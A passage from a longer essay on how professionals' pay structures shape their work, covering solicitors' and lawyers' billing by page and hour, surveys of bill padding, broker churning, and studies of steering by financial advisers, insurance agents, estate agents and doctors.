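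By 1864 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Westbury, wanted to go further and let attorneys agree their fees with clients. A writer in The Spectator opposed him that June, though he accepted that the evils of paying by length were "patent and on the surface". The writer argued that bargaining works when buyer and seller can judge what is being sold equally well, but in legal work the lawyer has all the knowledge. Even the lawyer cannot say beforehand how much trouble a case will give him, and a prisoner awaiting trial must hire somebody. The writer cited a Mrs Hatch, who had paid £40, far more than she could afford, for her husband's unsuccessful defence. In a later negligence case, her barrister insisted that the official who checked bills would not have valued the work at £10.

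The writer mainly feared that solicitors paid an agreed sum would be tempted to do as little as they could without outright neglect, whereas those paid by the page were tempted to be long-winded. Economists named this first problem undertreatment a century later, and researchers have since tested for it in studies of flat and contingent fees. A client who pays by the page can at least see the extra pages on her bill, but one who has paid a fixed sum may never find out that a useful witness wasn't called.

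Courts could not easily police the bargains either. A judge deciding whether a fee was reasonable would need an official to go through the work item by item, which officials were already doing. The writer preferred the Scottish practice of tying the fee for conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property, to the property's value, but admitted to having no remedy for lawsuits.

The *Solicitors Remuneration Act, 1881* allowed the Scottish idea and several others, but required none of them. General orders could set solicitors' pay as a percentage, a lump sum, a fixed sum for each document "without regard to length", or by "any other mode". A fixed sum for each document would still reward a solicitor for splitting one document into two. The orders could also take account of what solicitors ordinarily earned for similar business when the Act passed, so a new scale might preserve incomes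 that had come from long deeds.

Solicitors charged for conveyancing on percentage scales until 1 January 1973, so they earned nothing extra by lengthening a deed or taking longer over it. Ian Wright, who had been in practice for twenty years, defended the system in *Good news for house buyers?* just as it was ending. He argued that house buyers on tight budgets knew almost exactly what they would pay, and that solicitors spent almost no time working out bills. He conceded that its justice was "very rough", since expensive houses subsidised cheap ones and conveyancing subsidised everything else. In one of his examples, a Mrs Evans, who was not well off, wanted a letter to stop her neighbours from being nasty to her family. The interview and the letter took an hour, which experts on costs would have priced at £11.

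The new rule entitled solicitors to "a fair and reasonable fee" that took account of the work they did. Wright expected them to keep their old scale cards and add a surcharge that grew with inflation, rather than start recording their hours. He had an interest in the matter, and this was only a forecast. But he had noticed that people who have to price skill and labour without a measure of either tend to use whatever figure they already have, a difficulty that also affected the Act of 1845.

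### From services rendered to hours worked

American lawyers also used to set many fees by judgement. When a matter ended, the lawyer reviewed the file, considered how hard the work had been and what it had achieved, and sent a bill for services rendered. The American Bar Association's *ABA Commission on Billable Hours Report* (2002) describes this as a time of great trust, when fee disputes were rare. According to the legal scholar Jonathan Choi's *In Defense of the Billable Hour*, however, clients had long complained that such bills were opaque, though few companies employed anyone who could challenge them. Disputes would also be rare if clients could not tell whether they had been overcharged.

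Some lawyers began keeping rough notes of their time on the inside of file folders. In the 1950s and 1960s, consultants encouraged proper records, arguing that lawyers who kept them and billed by the hour made more money. Robert Hirshon, then president of the American Bar Association, gave further reasons for hourly billing in his preface to the report: antitrust concerns about bar associations' fee schedules, firms' wish to track their own productivity, and clients' demands to know what they were paying for. Hourly billing was partly a reform, and in one respect it clearly improved on billing by the page, because longer wording earned a lawyer more only if it took longer to write.

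Once firms billed by the hour, they also budgeted by the hour. Expected income was the number of hours times the rate, minus whatever the firm wrote off or could not collect. A firm that wanted more income had to raise its rates or its hours. During the 1970s and 1980s, firms set hour goals for partners and associates, the salaried lawyers below partner level. When competition kept rates from rising as fast as expenses, the firms asked for more hours, and the goals became commitments. By the 1990s, in the commission's view, many of these commitments had become unreasonable. Stephen Breyer, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in the foreword that a lawyer who must bill 2,100 hours a year spends perhaps 65 or 70 hours a week in the office.

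### How hours came to decide pay and promotion

By 2002, all but 22 of the 570 American lawyers who answered the commission's online questionnaire had a minimum annual target for billable hours. In *The Pressures of Billable Hours*, Parker and Ruschena (2011) report how such targets affected careers, drawing on a 2005 study by legal scholar Susan Fortney that covered 1,138 managing and 4,649 supervised lawyers. The supervised lawyers' firms expected an average of 1,887 billable hours a year. Respondents were clear that their bonuses and promotions depended on how far they exceeded the minimum, but more supervised lawyers (83%) than managers (67%) thought bonuses depended largely on hours.

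That gap might have arisen because the two groups worked at different firms. Parker and Ruschena could check this with a survey by the Legal Services Commission, which handles complaints about lawyers in Queensland, Australia. In 2010 it invited all 172 law firms in the state with at least seven lawyers to take part. Forty accepted, and the analysis covers 324 lawyers from the 25 firms where enough people answered. Of these lawyers, 86% had an hours target, typically about six hours a day, or 1,380 a year, which is modest by American standards.

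In the survey, partners and juniors in the same firms gave different answers about what their firm "always" or "mostly" took into account when judging a lawyer's performance.

| Taken into account | Partners | Other lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Amount billed | 84% | 79% |
| Client satisfaction | 77% | 61% |
| Efficiency | 72% | 62% |
| Ethical reputation | 61% | 33% |

Partners and juniors both put billing first, but the partners believed they also weighed many other things. The juniors' view probably affects how juniors work more than the partners' view does, whether or not it is accurate. One lawyer complained of regularly getting into trouble for not being a big biller, "even though my work is always done and my clients are happy".

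About 30% of the lawyers said their firm circulated a list ranking fee earners, and only three of those 95 said the list was anonymous. Lawyers at the same firm nearly always agreed on whether such a list existed, but they often disagreed about whether the firm paid bonuses for exceeding the target. In most firms, then, a lawyer could not be sure what an extra hundred hours would earn her, but where there was a list, she could see which colleagues those hours would move her above.

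According to the American Bar Association's commission, an efficient lawyer bills fewer hours than a slow one, and the difference in their rates seldom makes up for it. Lawyers don't have to plan the case at the outset, and their firm gains nothing by sending one person to a meeting instead of three. Hourly billing can also lead to too little work. Clients avoid telephoning because they are billed for the call, and lawyers under pressure to cut costs may skip steps that a case needs. In the oven dispute, the baker might put off the call in which she would have learned that the supplier was ready to settle.

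### What lawyers admit

When William Ross reviewed the evidence of billing abuse in *How Widespread Is Unethical Billing?* (2007), most of it was anecdotal, apart from a few sensational disbarments and prosecutions. To get firmer evidence, Ross, a law professor in Alabama, had surveyed American lawyers in 1991, 1995 and 2007. Trusted Advisor's *Dewey, Cheatham and Howe* relays his distinction between padding, which means billing for work that nobody did or exaggerating the time it took, and unnecessary work, which does the client no further good. Under these definitions, a lawyer can do unnecessary work and still record the hours truthfully.

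Ross's 1991 survey reached 272 lawyers in private practice and 80 who worked inside companies. Among the private practitioners, 12.3% said that lawyers frequently padded their hours, and 38% said that lawyers occasionally did. Ross also asked how bills would change if another method replaced billing by time. More than 40% of the company lawyers expected a moderate fall, compared with 9.3% of those in private practice. These answers are opinions, and they may depend as much on whether the respondent pays or sends the bills as on actual billing practices.

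The later surveys also asked lawyers about their own conduct. Overlawyered's *Bill padding, and lots of it* (2007) presents the main results side by side.

| | Mid-1990s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had sometimes done unnecessary tasks to increase billable output | 40.3% | 54.6% |
| Had double billed | 23% | 34.7% |
| Regarded double billing as unethical | 64.7% | 51.8% |

Double billing means charging two clients for the same time or work, as when a lawyer bills one client for her time on a flight and another for reading papers during it. About two-thirds of the lawyers in 2007 also knew of specific instances of padding, about the same share as in 1995.

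The first row matters most for distortion because it concerns the lawyers' own conduct, and they may have actually worked all of those hours. It is hard to dismiss, since people seldom confess to needless work they didn't do. But "sometimes" covers both a lawyer who once wrote a pointless memo and one who writes them every week, so the figure of 54.6% of lawyers doesn't show what share of hours clients could have done without.

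The two-thirds figure supports much less. Law Department Management Blog's *High rate of bill padding, according to 1996 survey?* objected to a similar result from Ross's previous survey, on the grounds that lawyers who know about padding are not necessarily admitting to it, and that the published wording set no limit on when the padding happened or how much was involved. If one lawyer in a firm of 100 were notorious for padding, the other 99 could all report knowing about it.

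The rising numbers also do not prove that conduct got worse. Fewer lawyers in 2007 thought double billing was wrong, so those who did it may have been more willing to admit it. Records from outside the firms cannot show whether conduct got worse, because an outsider who sees two hours on a bill has almost no way to discover that the work took one (Justia Verdict, 2014).

In Queensland, 23% of the lawyers had seen a colleague pad a bill for work not done, and 34% had had concerns about billing in their firm. Lawyers with an hours target were more likely to have seen padding (24%) than those without one (9%). This is weak evidence that targets encourage padding, because only 43 lawyers had no target, so the 9% amounts to about four people. When Parker and Ruschena compared whole firms, they found no significant link between reports of padding and the use of targets, bonuses or ranking lists.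 They concluded that the rumours and expectations inside a firm matter more than its formal billing system, and that the pressure will last as long as firms judge lawyers by the income they bring in.

They may be right, but this comparison could easily have missed a large effect. Only four of the 25 firms had no daily target. On average, 10% of the lawyers in those firms had seen padding, against 22% in the others, a difference that would matter if it held up in a larger sample. Nearly all the firms billed mainly by the hour, so the survey could not show whether lawyers behave better under other kinds of fees. The firms had also volunteered for an ethics check, and Parker and Ruschena expect them to be better behaved than most.

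The written comments show how a lawyer can pad a bill without feeling dishonest. Some respondents thought strict timekeeping undervalued templates they had built up over years, so they felt entitled to add hours when they reused them. They could instead have raised their rates or agreed on a fixed fee. None of them mentioned ever cutting a bill because efficient work had turned out to be worth little to the client.

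Lawyers and their firms also leave some hours off bills. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Billing Efficiency and Write Downs* (2023) found that partners who failed to report their own time most often did so because they had been getting up to speed on an unfamiliar area of law. Firms also write down hours because juniors took too long, and 26% of partners called it extremely important to reduce such losses. So clients do not pay for all of the training and inefficiency that critics of hourly billing complain about. In the same survey, 75% of junior associates did not know their own hourly rate after discounts, so they did not know what clients paid for an hour of their work.

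### The case for the hour

Choi's defence begins with a company's in-house lawyer who has worked at a law firm herself. As a client, she is more like the insurer with 300 similar claims a year than like the baker. The bill shows her the rate and how the firm spent its time. Since she knows roughly how long such matters take, she can set a ceiling in advance, dispute an excessive charge, or take her business elsewhere. Many partners expect this and cut the bill before she sees it.

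On this view, every way of paying a lawyer leaves him some temptation, to do too much if he is paid by the hour and too little if he is paid a fixed fee. But an experienced client can find evidence of too much work in an itemised bill, while a short file won't show her an argument the lawyer never thought of. If all fees distort the work, she has good reason to choose the one whose distortion she can see. The two-task model left this out because its client could not look at the score and object.

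Choi tests the idea against a rival theory, in which fees depend on who can better bear the risk that a case will take longer than planned. Under that theory, a small firm with giant clients should bill by the hour and leave the risk to them. But some of the best-known exceptions to hourly billing are such firms. Wachtell, a New York firm with 272 lawyers when Choi wrote, typically takes a percentage of the deals it works on. Bartlit Beck, with 83 lawyers and clients such as Amazon, refuses to bill by the hour. At the other end of the market, lawyers who practise alone often charge flat fees for wills and house sales. Hourly billing prevails in between, where companies repeatedly buy work they understand. A grandfather planning his estate would struggle to judge an hourly bill, and so would a company facing its first hostile takeover.

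The defence therefore implies that people like the baker should avoid hourly fees, and Choi gives an example. A lawsuit would recover $1,500. Legal fees would be $1,000 if the case is easy and $3,000 if it is hard, and the two are equally likely. Only the lawyer can tell which it is. If paid by the hour, he would take the case either way, so the client could expect to pay $2,000 and lose $500. If she offered a fixed $1,000 instead, he would accept only if the case was easy, and she would then gain $500.

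The historical part of the argument is weaker. Choi dates the spread of hourly billing to the 1970s, when companies built up large legal departments that wanted something they could check. The commission says most medium-sized and large firms had switched by the late 1960s, and that consultants had promised them more money. If the commission's dates are right, many firms switched before companies built up those departments. Perhaps firms adopted hourly billing for the income, and companies kept it because they had learned to read the bills.

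In-house lawyers are also agents of the company, with interests of their own. The American Bar Association's commission observed that outside firms spare them lost weekends, tedious travel and hard decisions, so a mid-level in-house lawyer has little reason to challenge those firms. She would be more comfortable questioning six hours billed for a deposition than asking whether the company needed the deposition.

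Firms have their own reasons for liking hours. Many that charge in other ways still make their lawyers record time, as Choi notes, so the record must be useful for something besides billing. Partners can use it to compare a tax adviser with a trial lawyer, even though their results have almost nothing in common. Counting hours also means that nobody has to say what the work was worth. In one of the commission's examples, a firm charges $21,000 for obtaining a permit to discharge waste water, and neither the firm nor the client can say with confidence that the permit was worth that. Firms also profit from the hours their associates bill. One writer cited by Parker and Ruschena estimated that an associate had to bring in about three times her salary. At $200 an hour, an associate on $100,000 would need to bill and collect 1,500 hours.

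A firm has good reason to list hours on an invoice if an expert client will check them, but that doesn't explain why it would pay bonuses for hours or post a ranking of its lawyers by hours billed. The client could check the bill just as well if the firm promoted people for something else, and she would have less to object to.

### When an afternoon's work takes an hour

In 2002 the commission complained that hourly billing did not reward lawyers for using technology. Firms paid for new systems, finished their work sooner and had fewer hours to bill. When competition kept them from raising their rates, they came under more pressure to find other hours to bill. Generative AI, which can draft a contract or a legal memo on request, could make this problem much larger.

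In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee said in Formal Opinion 512 that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, including when they use AI. If a lawyer takes 15 minutes to give an AI tool the information for a pleading, she may bill for those 15 minutes and the time she needs to check the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved her. The committee added that a flat fee may become unreasonable if a tool makes the work much faster and the lawyer charges the same as before.

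Suppose the baker's law firm used to spend five hours on a court document, and a lawyer can now prepare it in 15 minutes and check it in 45. At £200 an hour, the bill falls from £1,000 to £200. The firm would have to charge £1,000 an hour to earn as much from the document, and a client who remembers the old rate may refuse to pay that.

The rule also relies on a timesheet that clients will find harder to check. An in-house lawyer can challenge an hourly bill because she knows how long the work usually takes. While tools are changing how long it takes from one year to the next, five hours may still look normal to her when the work really took one. By Choi's reasoning, companies should then find hourly bills less useful, at least until they learn the new times.

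AI's effect inside a firm depends largely on what happens to its billing targets. Suppose an associate must bill 1,800 hours a year and spends half of them on drafting. If AI cuts that drafting time by four-fifths, her 900 hours become 180, and she is 720 hours short. With enough new clients, she could fill the gap with useful work. Otherwise, if the firm keeps the target, she must miss it, invent hours or do work that nobody needs.

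## Do professionals paid per transaction steer their clients?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a client needed an hour of legal work, but they can check stock trades more easily because brokerage firms record the date, price and cost of each one. Anyone with those records can calculate how much a customer's investments had to earn to cover the cost of trading. Brokers who earn a commission on every trade are therefore a good place to look for steering, which means recommending a transaction because it pays the professional. Researchers have also looked for steering among financial advisers, insurance agents, estate agents and doctors. Their methods rule out some innocent explanations but not others.

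### What churning costs a customer

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees, regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA calls trading excessive if it earns the broker commissions but is not in the customer's best interest. Excessive trading is churning if the broker intends to defraud the customer or recklessly disregards her interests. A broker who sincerely believes that a ruinous strategy will help the customer may therefore trade excessively without churning.

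Investigators rely mainly on two figures. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) defines the turnover rate as the total value of purchases in an account divided by the average amount the customer has invested there, excluding borrowed money. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return the customer needs to cover commissions and other expenses. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 460-20C-170*, a rule on excessive trading, calculates it as total commissions and costs divided by the average net equity in the account.

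Suppose a retired teacher has an average of $100,000 in her account, none of it borrowed. Over a year her broker buys $800,000 of shares for her, selling each holding to pay for the next. Her turnover rate is 8. If commissions and other costs come to $24,000, her cost-to-equity ratio is 24%, so her shares must return 24% before she makes any money.

When a broker keeps replacing one holding with another, the cost-to-equity ratio is roughly the turnover rate multiplied by the combined charge for buying and selling. The teacher's broker could reach 24% by turning the account over eight times and charging 1.5% on each purchase and 1.5% on each sale. The same calculation gives the following ratios for other accounts.

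| Combined charge for buying and selling | Turnover of 2 | Turnover of 6 | Turnover of 8 | Turnover of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 6% | 18% | 24% | 51% |
| 6% | 12% | 36% | 48% | 102% |

Stewart Brown's *Churning* argues from 23 actual cases that turnover is a poor guide to the damage, because an account can turn over 17 times a year and lose less than 2% to costs if trading is cheap enough. The harm comes from the commissions, so Brown proposed measuring them as a share of the customer's equity and comparing the result with the usual return on shares.

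### Thresholds and the current rule

Regulators still use both figures. According to FINRA's notice, a turnover rate of six or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading, but neither is a fixed limit. The SEC once found a turnover of only 3.21 excessive because the customers wanted conservative investments. In a 1989 case, a turnover of 9.6 was acceptable because the customers wanted to speculate and could afford the losses. Selling holdings soon after buying them in order to buy others can prove excessive trading without either ratio.

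FINRA once also had to prove that the broker controlled the account, either because he had formal authority to trade or because the customer routinely followhis advice and could not judge it for herself. In 2018 FINRA complained that the second test in effect asked customers to admit that they lacked sophistication. It also gave an unscrupulous broker a defence if his customer knew a little about markets, even though such basic knowledge does not help anyone see that the eighth switch of the year was unnecessary.

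FINRA's current rule, *2111. Suitability*, no longer mentions control. It requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of trades is not excessive for the customer, even if each trade looks suitable alone. Since June 2020, this rule has not applied where a newer federal regulation does, and that regulation covers most advice to people investing for themselves or their families. *Regulation best interest*, as published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, has a similar requirement about series of trades and also bars brokers from putting their own interests ahead of the customer's. Neither sets a numerical threshold, but FINRA still treats ratios above 20% and turnover above six as warning signs.

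### Twenty accounts at Reid & Rudiger

FINRA's *Order Accepting Offer of Settlement* (2026) describes how ordinary-looking trades added up for 20 customers of Reid & Rudiger, a small New York firm, between February 2018 and October 2023. Edward Rudiger and Clifford Reid found most of their customers by cold calling. They would recommend a large holding in a well-known company, then call again, usually one to three months later, with new research and advice to sell it and buy something else. They generally charged 2% to 4% on each purchase and each sale, and the firm nearly always added $99 per trade.

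Each switch therefore cost the customer about 4% to 8%. In Rudiger's 15 accounts, the yearly turnover rate ranged from 6.92 to 17.33 and the cost-to-equity ratio from about 35% to 112%. At the highest ratio, the account would have had to more than double in a year for the customer to break even.

Those 15 customers paid about $2.05 million in trading costs, including interest on borrowed money, and lost about $2 million. If FINRA counted the losses after costs, the shares roughly broke even before costs, and the trading costs caused the losses. In Reid's five accounts, the costs were about $150,000 and the losses about $700,000, so bad investments must explain most of those losses.

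The paperwork made the costs hard to see. Most trade confirmations gave customers the firm's markup in dollars per share, but not as a total or a percentage. At least two customers thought the $99 charge was the whole commission. In 2015 the SEC had told the firm that the charge, then called a handling fee, looked excessive and was largely another commission, and the firm renamed it a "service charge".

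FINRA found that the brokers had recommended many of the same trades to numerous customers, whatever the customers' finances or investment goals. That counts against a defense the brokers might offer, that their customers wanted to speculate, though the firm's written procedures did describe its clientele as wealthy and sophisticated. FINRA concluded that the brokers churned eight of the 20 accounts. Their supervisors could have calculated both ratios at any time but never did. FINRA expelled the firm, barred the two brokers, and suspended the supervisors for three months and fined them $5,000 each. All of them settled without admitting or denying the findings.

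A case like this proves that commissions can ruin a customer's returns, but it can't show how often they do, because regulators pursue the worst accounts they find. FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS* still lists excessive trading among the faults FINRA finds at firms, but doesn't give a number.

### Advice to people who were not really clients

Researchers can use an audit study to learn how ordinary advisers treat ordinary clients. They train people to pose as clients, give each one a story and a set of investments, and record what the advisers recommend. Real clients choose their advisers and may ask for bad investments, so bad results do not prove bad advice. In an audit, the researchers decide what the client owns and asks for.

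Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, used this method on American financial advisers. Schoar later explained the motive to Congress. Many advisers live on fees from customers, and if those customers know little about finance, honest advisers may lose business to rivals who make exaggerated claims. More competition would not necessarily solve the problem.

The auditors brought different portfolios to their meetings. Some had been chasing returns by moving money into whatever had recently gone up. Others held shares in the company they supposedly worked for, or index funds, which copy a whole market and charge very low fees.

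The portfolios differ in whether the client is making a mistake and whether the adviser would gain by correcting it. A client who chases returns is making a mistake, but the adviser can earn fees from the funds she moves into. A client with too many of her employer's shares is also making a mistake, because if the company failed she could lose her job and her savings together. Here the adviser has a reason to tell her to diversify, since he would earn fees on whatever she bought instead. The client with index funds may not be making a mistake, but the adviser earns little unless she sells them.

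The advisers failed to correct their clients' errors and often reinforced those that served the advisers' interests. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees for having managers pick the investments, even when the client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio.

That last piece of advice can be expensive without looking like a loss. Suppose a client has $100,000 in index funds that charge 0.1% a year, and her adviser moves her into funds that charge 1%. If both earn 5% a year before fees, she will have about $219,000 after 20 years instead of about $260,000. Her statement will show that her money has more than doubled, so she may well be grateful to him.

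The clients' own tastes cannot explain this advice, because the researchers chose the portfolios. The advisers were not simply agreeing with their clients either, since they encouraged the returns-chaser but did not praise the index funds.

Sincere error is harder to rule out. An adviser may believe that a good fund manager earns his fee, and some advisers invest their own savings the same way. The audit also varied the client's story but not the adviser's pay, so it can't show what the same person would have recommended on a salary. It does show that the advice tended to favour the adviser's income, which we would expect if advisers were steering clients, but also if they had come to believe in what they sell.

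### Insurance that nobody should prefer

Honest disagreement is a weaker excuse when the recommended product is worse for almost everyone. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) report a series of field experiments on Indian life insurance agents. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable, "strictly dominated" products that paid high commissions. A product is strictly dominated if the customer could have bought something better whatever happened to her later.

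Researchers ran the project in Chennai in 2010 and 2011 to explain why whole life insurance persists in India, according to *Bad Advice*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of poverty researchers. Whole life insurance combines cover with savings. Term insurance pays only if the customer dies within an agreed period, and it is much cheaper.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a whole life policy costs 10,000 rupees a year and a term policy with the same death benefit costs 2,000. A customer who buys the term policy can put the other 8,000 in the bank every year. If her balance always exceeds any extra amount the whole life policy would have paid by then, she is better off with the term policy whether she dies next year or lives to 90.

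Neither a cautious customer nor an impatient one has a reason to choose the dominated policy, but someone with little self-control might. She may know that she would otherwise spend the 8,000 rupees, and a yearly premium would force her to save. But an agent who recommended the policy for this reason would first have to find out whether she had trouble saving.

Anagol and colleagues also found that agents went along with the beliefs of uninformed customers, even when those beliefs were wrong. An agent who earns nothing without a sale has good reason to do this, because a customer he contradicts may leave. He then harms the customer without having to persuade him. The agents also seemed to aim for the largest total premium, which determined their commission.

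None of this entirely rules out the possibility that the agents were as confused as their customers, but a change in the rules gives better evidence about their motives. In the 2013 version of the work, Anagol and colleagues found that when agents had to disclose their commission on one product, they began to recommend other products that also paid high commissions but did not require disclosure.

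An agent who had recommended the first product only because he thought it was the best would have had no reason to change his mind under the new rule. If he feared that customers would object to the commission once they saw it, he could have switched to a product with a low commission, which would have been easier to explain. The agents' response protected their income, so confusion alone is a poor explanation for it. The episode also shows why a disclosure rule that covers one product may do little for customers, which any remedy for commissions has to address.

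### Houses that estate agents sell for themselves

Another way to detect steering is to look at what professionals do when they are their own clients. Han and Hong (2020) note that more than 80% of American home buyers and sellers use a licensed estate agent. Agents also sell their own houses.

The usual commission at the time of the research was 6% of the sale price, according to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent each took 3% and gave about half of that to their firms, so the seller's agent kept about 1.5%.

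If a real estate agent sells a client's house for $300,000 instead of $290,000, the client receives another $9,400 after commission, while the agent's own share rises by $150, from $4,350 to $4,500. To earn that $150, he may have to arrange more viewings and pay for more advertising, since agents bear much of the cost of marketing a house. He may well earn more by accepting the lower offer today and moving on to the next house.

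The broker's commission rewards the number of trades, which in itself does nothing for the customer. The estate agent's commission rewards a higher price, which his client wants. In the two-task model, his score would match the client's interest, but his bonus would be far too small. Most of his pay depends on completing the sale, so his commission works much like a flat fee per transaction, even though it is formally a share of the price.

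In *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2005) tested whether real estate agents sell their own homes differently from their clients' homes. They compared about 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, including roughly 3,300 in which the agent owned the house. After they adjusted for many house characteristics, the agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer than clients' homes. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, of which an agent selling for a client would receive about $167.

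The agents may have been more patient. An agent who is moving across town can wait longer than a client who has to start a job in another city. For most owners, though, the wait would cost little. Interest on a $300,000 mortgage at 6% comes to about $470 over nine and a half days, so an owner would need an urgent reason to turn down $11,100. Fear of risk may explain more, because a seller who refuses an offer does not know that a better one is coming. The average gain includes people who held out and regretted it.

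The houses may also have differed in ways the data missed. Agents see hundreds of homes, so they may buy better ones or know which repairs are worth making before a sale. Counts of bedrooms and bathrooms don't capture a pleasant view or a quiet neighbour, and a difference of 3.7% is small enough for such things to matter. But a better house should sell for more without taking longer to sell, so the longer wait suggests that the agents held out for more money.

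Levitt and Syverson also found that the gaps were larger in places where agents knew much more than their clients. We would expect this if clients accept offers because they cannot judge their agent's advice. Differences in patience and kitchen quality could produce the same pattern only if they were also larger in those places.

Han and Hong cite another study, by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas in 2005, that also found that agents' own homes sold for more and took longer to sell. This strengthens the case that the difference is real, but the study makes the same kind of comparison, so the same doubts about the cause remain. Neither study shows how the clients lost money. Some agents may have steered clients into accepting low offers, while others may have given honest advice but worked less hard to find buyers, which has a similar result for the client but isn't steering.

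### When the mother is a doctor

Caesarean sections, or C-sections, allow a better test than the Swiss figures on how often doctors have surgery, because researchers can compare mothers who are doctors with similar mothers in the same hospitals. The American Economic Association describes the C-section as the most common inpatient surgery in the United States.

In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) used birth records from California and Texas and found that mothers who were doctors were about 10% less likely to have a C-section than comparable mothers who were not. For example, if 30 in every 100 comparable mothers had a C-section, about 27 in every 100 doctors would. Only a quarter of the difference arose because doctors went to different hospitals or obstetricians.

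A contractor identified the doctors in the Californian data by matching the mothers' names with a file of practising physicians. Johnson and Rehavi's online appendix describes the matching as probabilistic, so some matches were probably wrong. Such errors would put mothers who aren't doctors in the doctors' group and make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference may be somewhat larger.

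Mothers who were doctors might still have had fewer C-sections because they were fitter or disliked surgery. California's hospitals allow a check on this, because health maintenance organisations (HMOs) own some of them. An HMO receives a fixed payment for each member's care, so an extra operation costs it money and brings in none. In the 2013 version of their paper, Johnson and Rehavi report that financial incentives had a large effect on whether other mothers had C-sections but relatively little effect on whether doctors did.

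Fitness or a dislike of surgery would lower doctors' own surgery rates in every hospital, but neither explains why the hospital's finances matter so much more for other women. The simplest explanation is that patients who understand the choice are harder to steer.

Some doubts remain. Women choose their health insurance, so those who give birth in HMO hospitals may differ from other mothers. An obstetrician may also take more care with a colleague, or worry that she will notice a mistake and complain. And obstetricians may operate partly to save time as well as for the fee, since surgery can end a long labour.

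The mothers who were doctors also had better health outcomes. If the extra C-sections had protected ordinary mothers, we would expect the doctors, who had fewer of them, to have done worse. Better general health could explain some of the doctors' advantage, but the result makes it unlikely that they were missing useful surgery.

If 27 of the 30 C-sections in the example would have taken place even with an informed patient, only three depended on the mother's ignorance. Steering on this scale would be almost impossible for one patient to detect, but it could still add up to a great many operations across a state.

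### What happens when the fee changes

All these comparisons vary the client and hold the professional's pay roughly fixed, except where hospitals differ. A more direct approach is to change the fee and see whether the work changes. Fees usually change for reasons connected with the work, such as new equipment or rising demand, so researchers need a fee change unrelated to patients.

*Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) studies a change in doctors' fees under Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Medicare adjusts these fees by region. In 1997 it merged many of the regions, which raised fees in some areas relative to others. As a result, a doctor could be paid more for the same operation even though her patients' medical needs had not changed.

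On average, a 2% rise in fees led to a 3% rise in the amount of care. Suppose a practice performs 1,000 procedures at $100 each. If the fee rises to $102 and the practice then performs 1,030, its income rises from $100,000 to $105,060. Of that increase, $2,000 comes from the higher fee on the original procedures and $3,060 comes from the additional procedures. An insurer that budgeted only for the higher fee would have covered less than half of the increase.

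These doctors did more work when their fees rose, whereas a doctor who only wanted to earn a certain income could have done less.

The exact size of the effect is less certain. An earlier version of *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* estimated a 5% increase in care for the same 2% rise in fees. In both versions, the response was stronger for elective procedures, such as cataract surgery, than for care that leaves doctors less choice. That makes sense if money influences judgement, because a surgeon has more discretion over whether to operate on a slightly cloudy lens than on a broken hip.

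Because the fee changes came from redrawing a map, differences between patients in health, caution or patience are unlikely explanations. Those differences would have had to change at the same time and in the same places as the fees. Doctors' sincere beliefs are also an unlikely explanation, since a new boundary gives no medical reason to operate more often. Of the designs discussed here, this one gives the clearest evidence that pay affects how much work professionals do.

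The evidence that the additional work harms anyone is much weaker. A practice that earns more from cataract surgery might open on Saturdays and treat people who had been waiting for months, or it might talk patients with good sight into operations they don't need. Both would appear in the records as more cataract surgery, and a patient who sees well afterwards may not know whether she needed the operation.

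## How does behaviour drift once activity is scored, and do the professionals know it?

When Medicare raised some doctors' fees, those doctors provided more care, but billing records don't show what they were thinking. Some may have decided to operate more often for the money, while others may have gradually come to believe that a slightly cloudy lens needs surgery. Both can lead to behavioural drift, the gradual movement of people's habits towards whatever a score counts.

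Suppose the baker's law firm starts ranking its lawyers by billed hours, and ten years later its disputes take twice as long to settle. The lawyers may have learned that long cases lead to promotion. The firm may have hired and kept lawyers who enjoy long cases. Newcomers may have copied their colleagues. Or the whole firm may have come to believe that spending more hours on a case serves the client better. Lawyers who learned that long cases lead to promotion probably know they are drawing cases out. The rest may believe they are serving the baker.

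### Learning what pays

The job-training centres timed trainees' release dates to suit the programme year, which is the clearest evidence that people learn what raises their score. Hiring can't explain the timing, because the centres did not replace their staff every spring. A sincere belief about training can't explain it either, because such a belief would not change with the accounting calendar. The staff must have understood the rule and worked around it, although they may have thought of a release date as mere paperwork.

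The Medicare result is less clear about whether higher fees led the same doctors to operate more, because the fees may also have drawn more doctors to the areas that paid better.

### Advisers who buy what they sell

The American audit study could not show whether advisers believed in the costly funds they recommended. One way to find out is to look at what advisers buy for themselves.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compares how a large sample of Canadian advisers invested their own money with how they advised their clients to invest. CXO Advisory's summary of a 2017 draft, *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, puts the sample at 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two large firms between 1999 and 2013. Most advisers invested their own money as they advised their clients to. They traded often, chased returns, preferred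 expensive, actively managed funds and diversified too little.

The advisers' net returns were about −3% a year, presumably relative to a market benchmark, and close to their clients'. Before fees, the advisers did slightly worse than their clients, at −0.68% a year against 0.14%, so they were not keeping the best investments for themselves.

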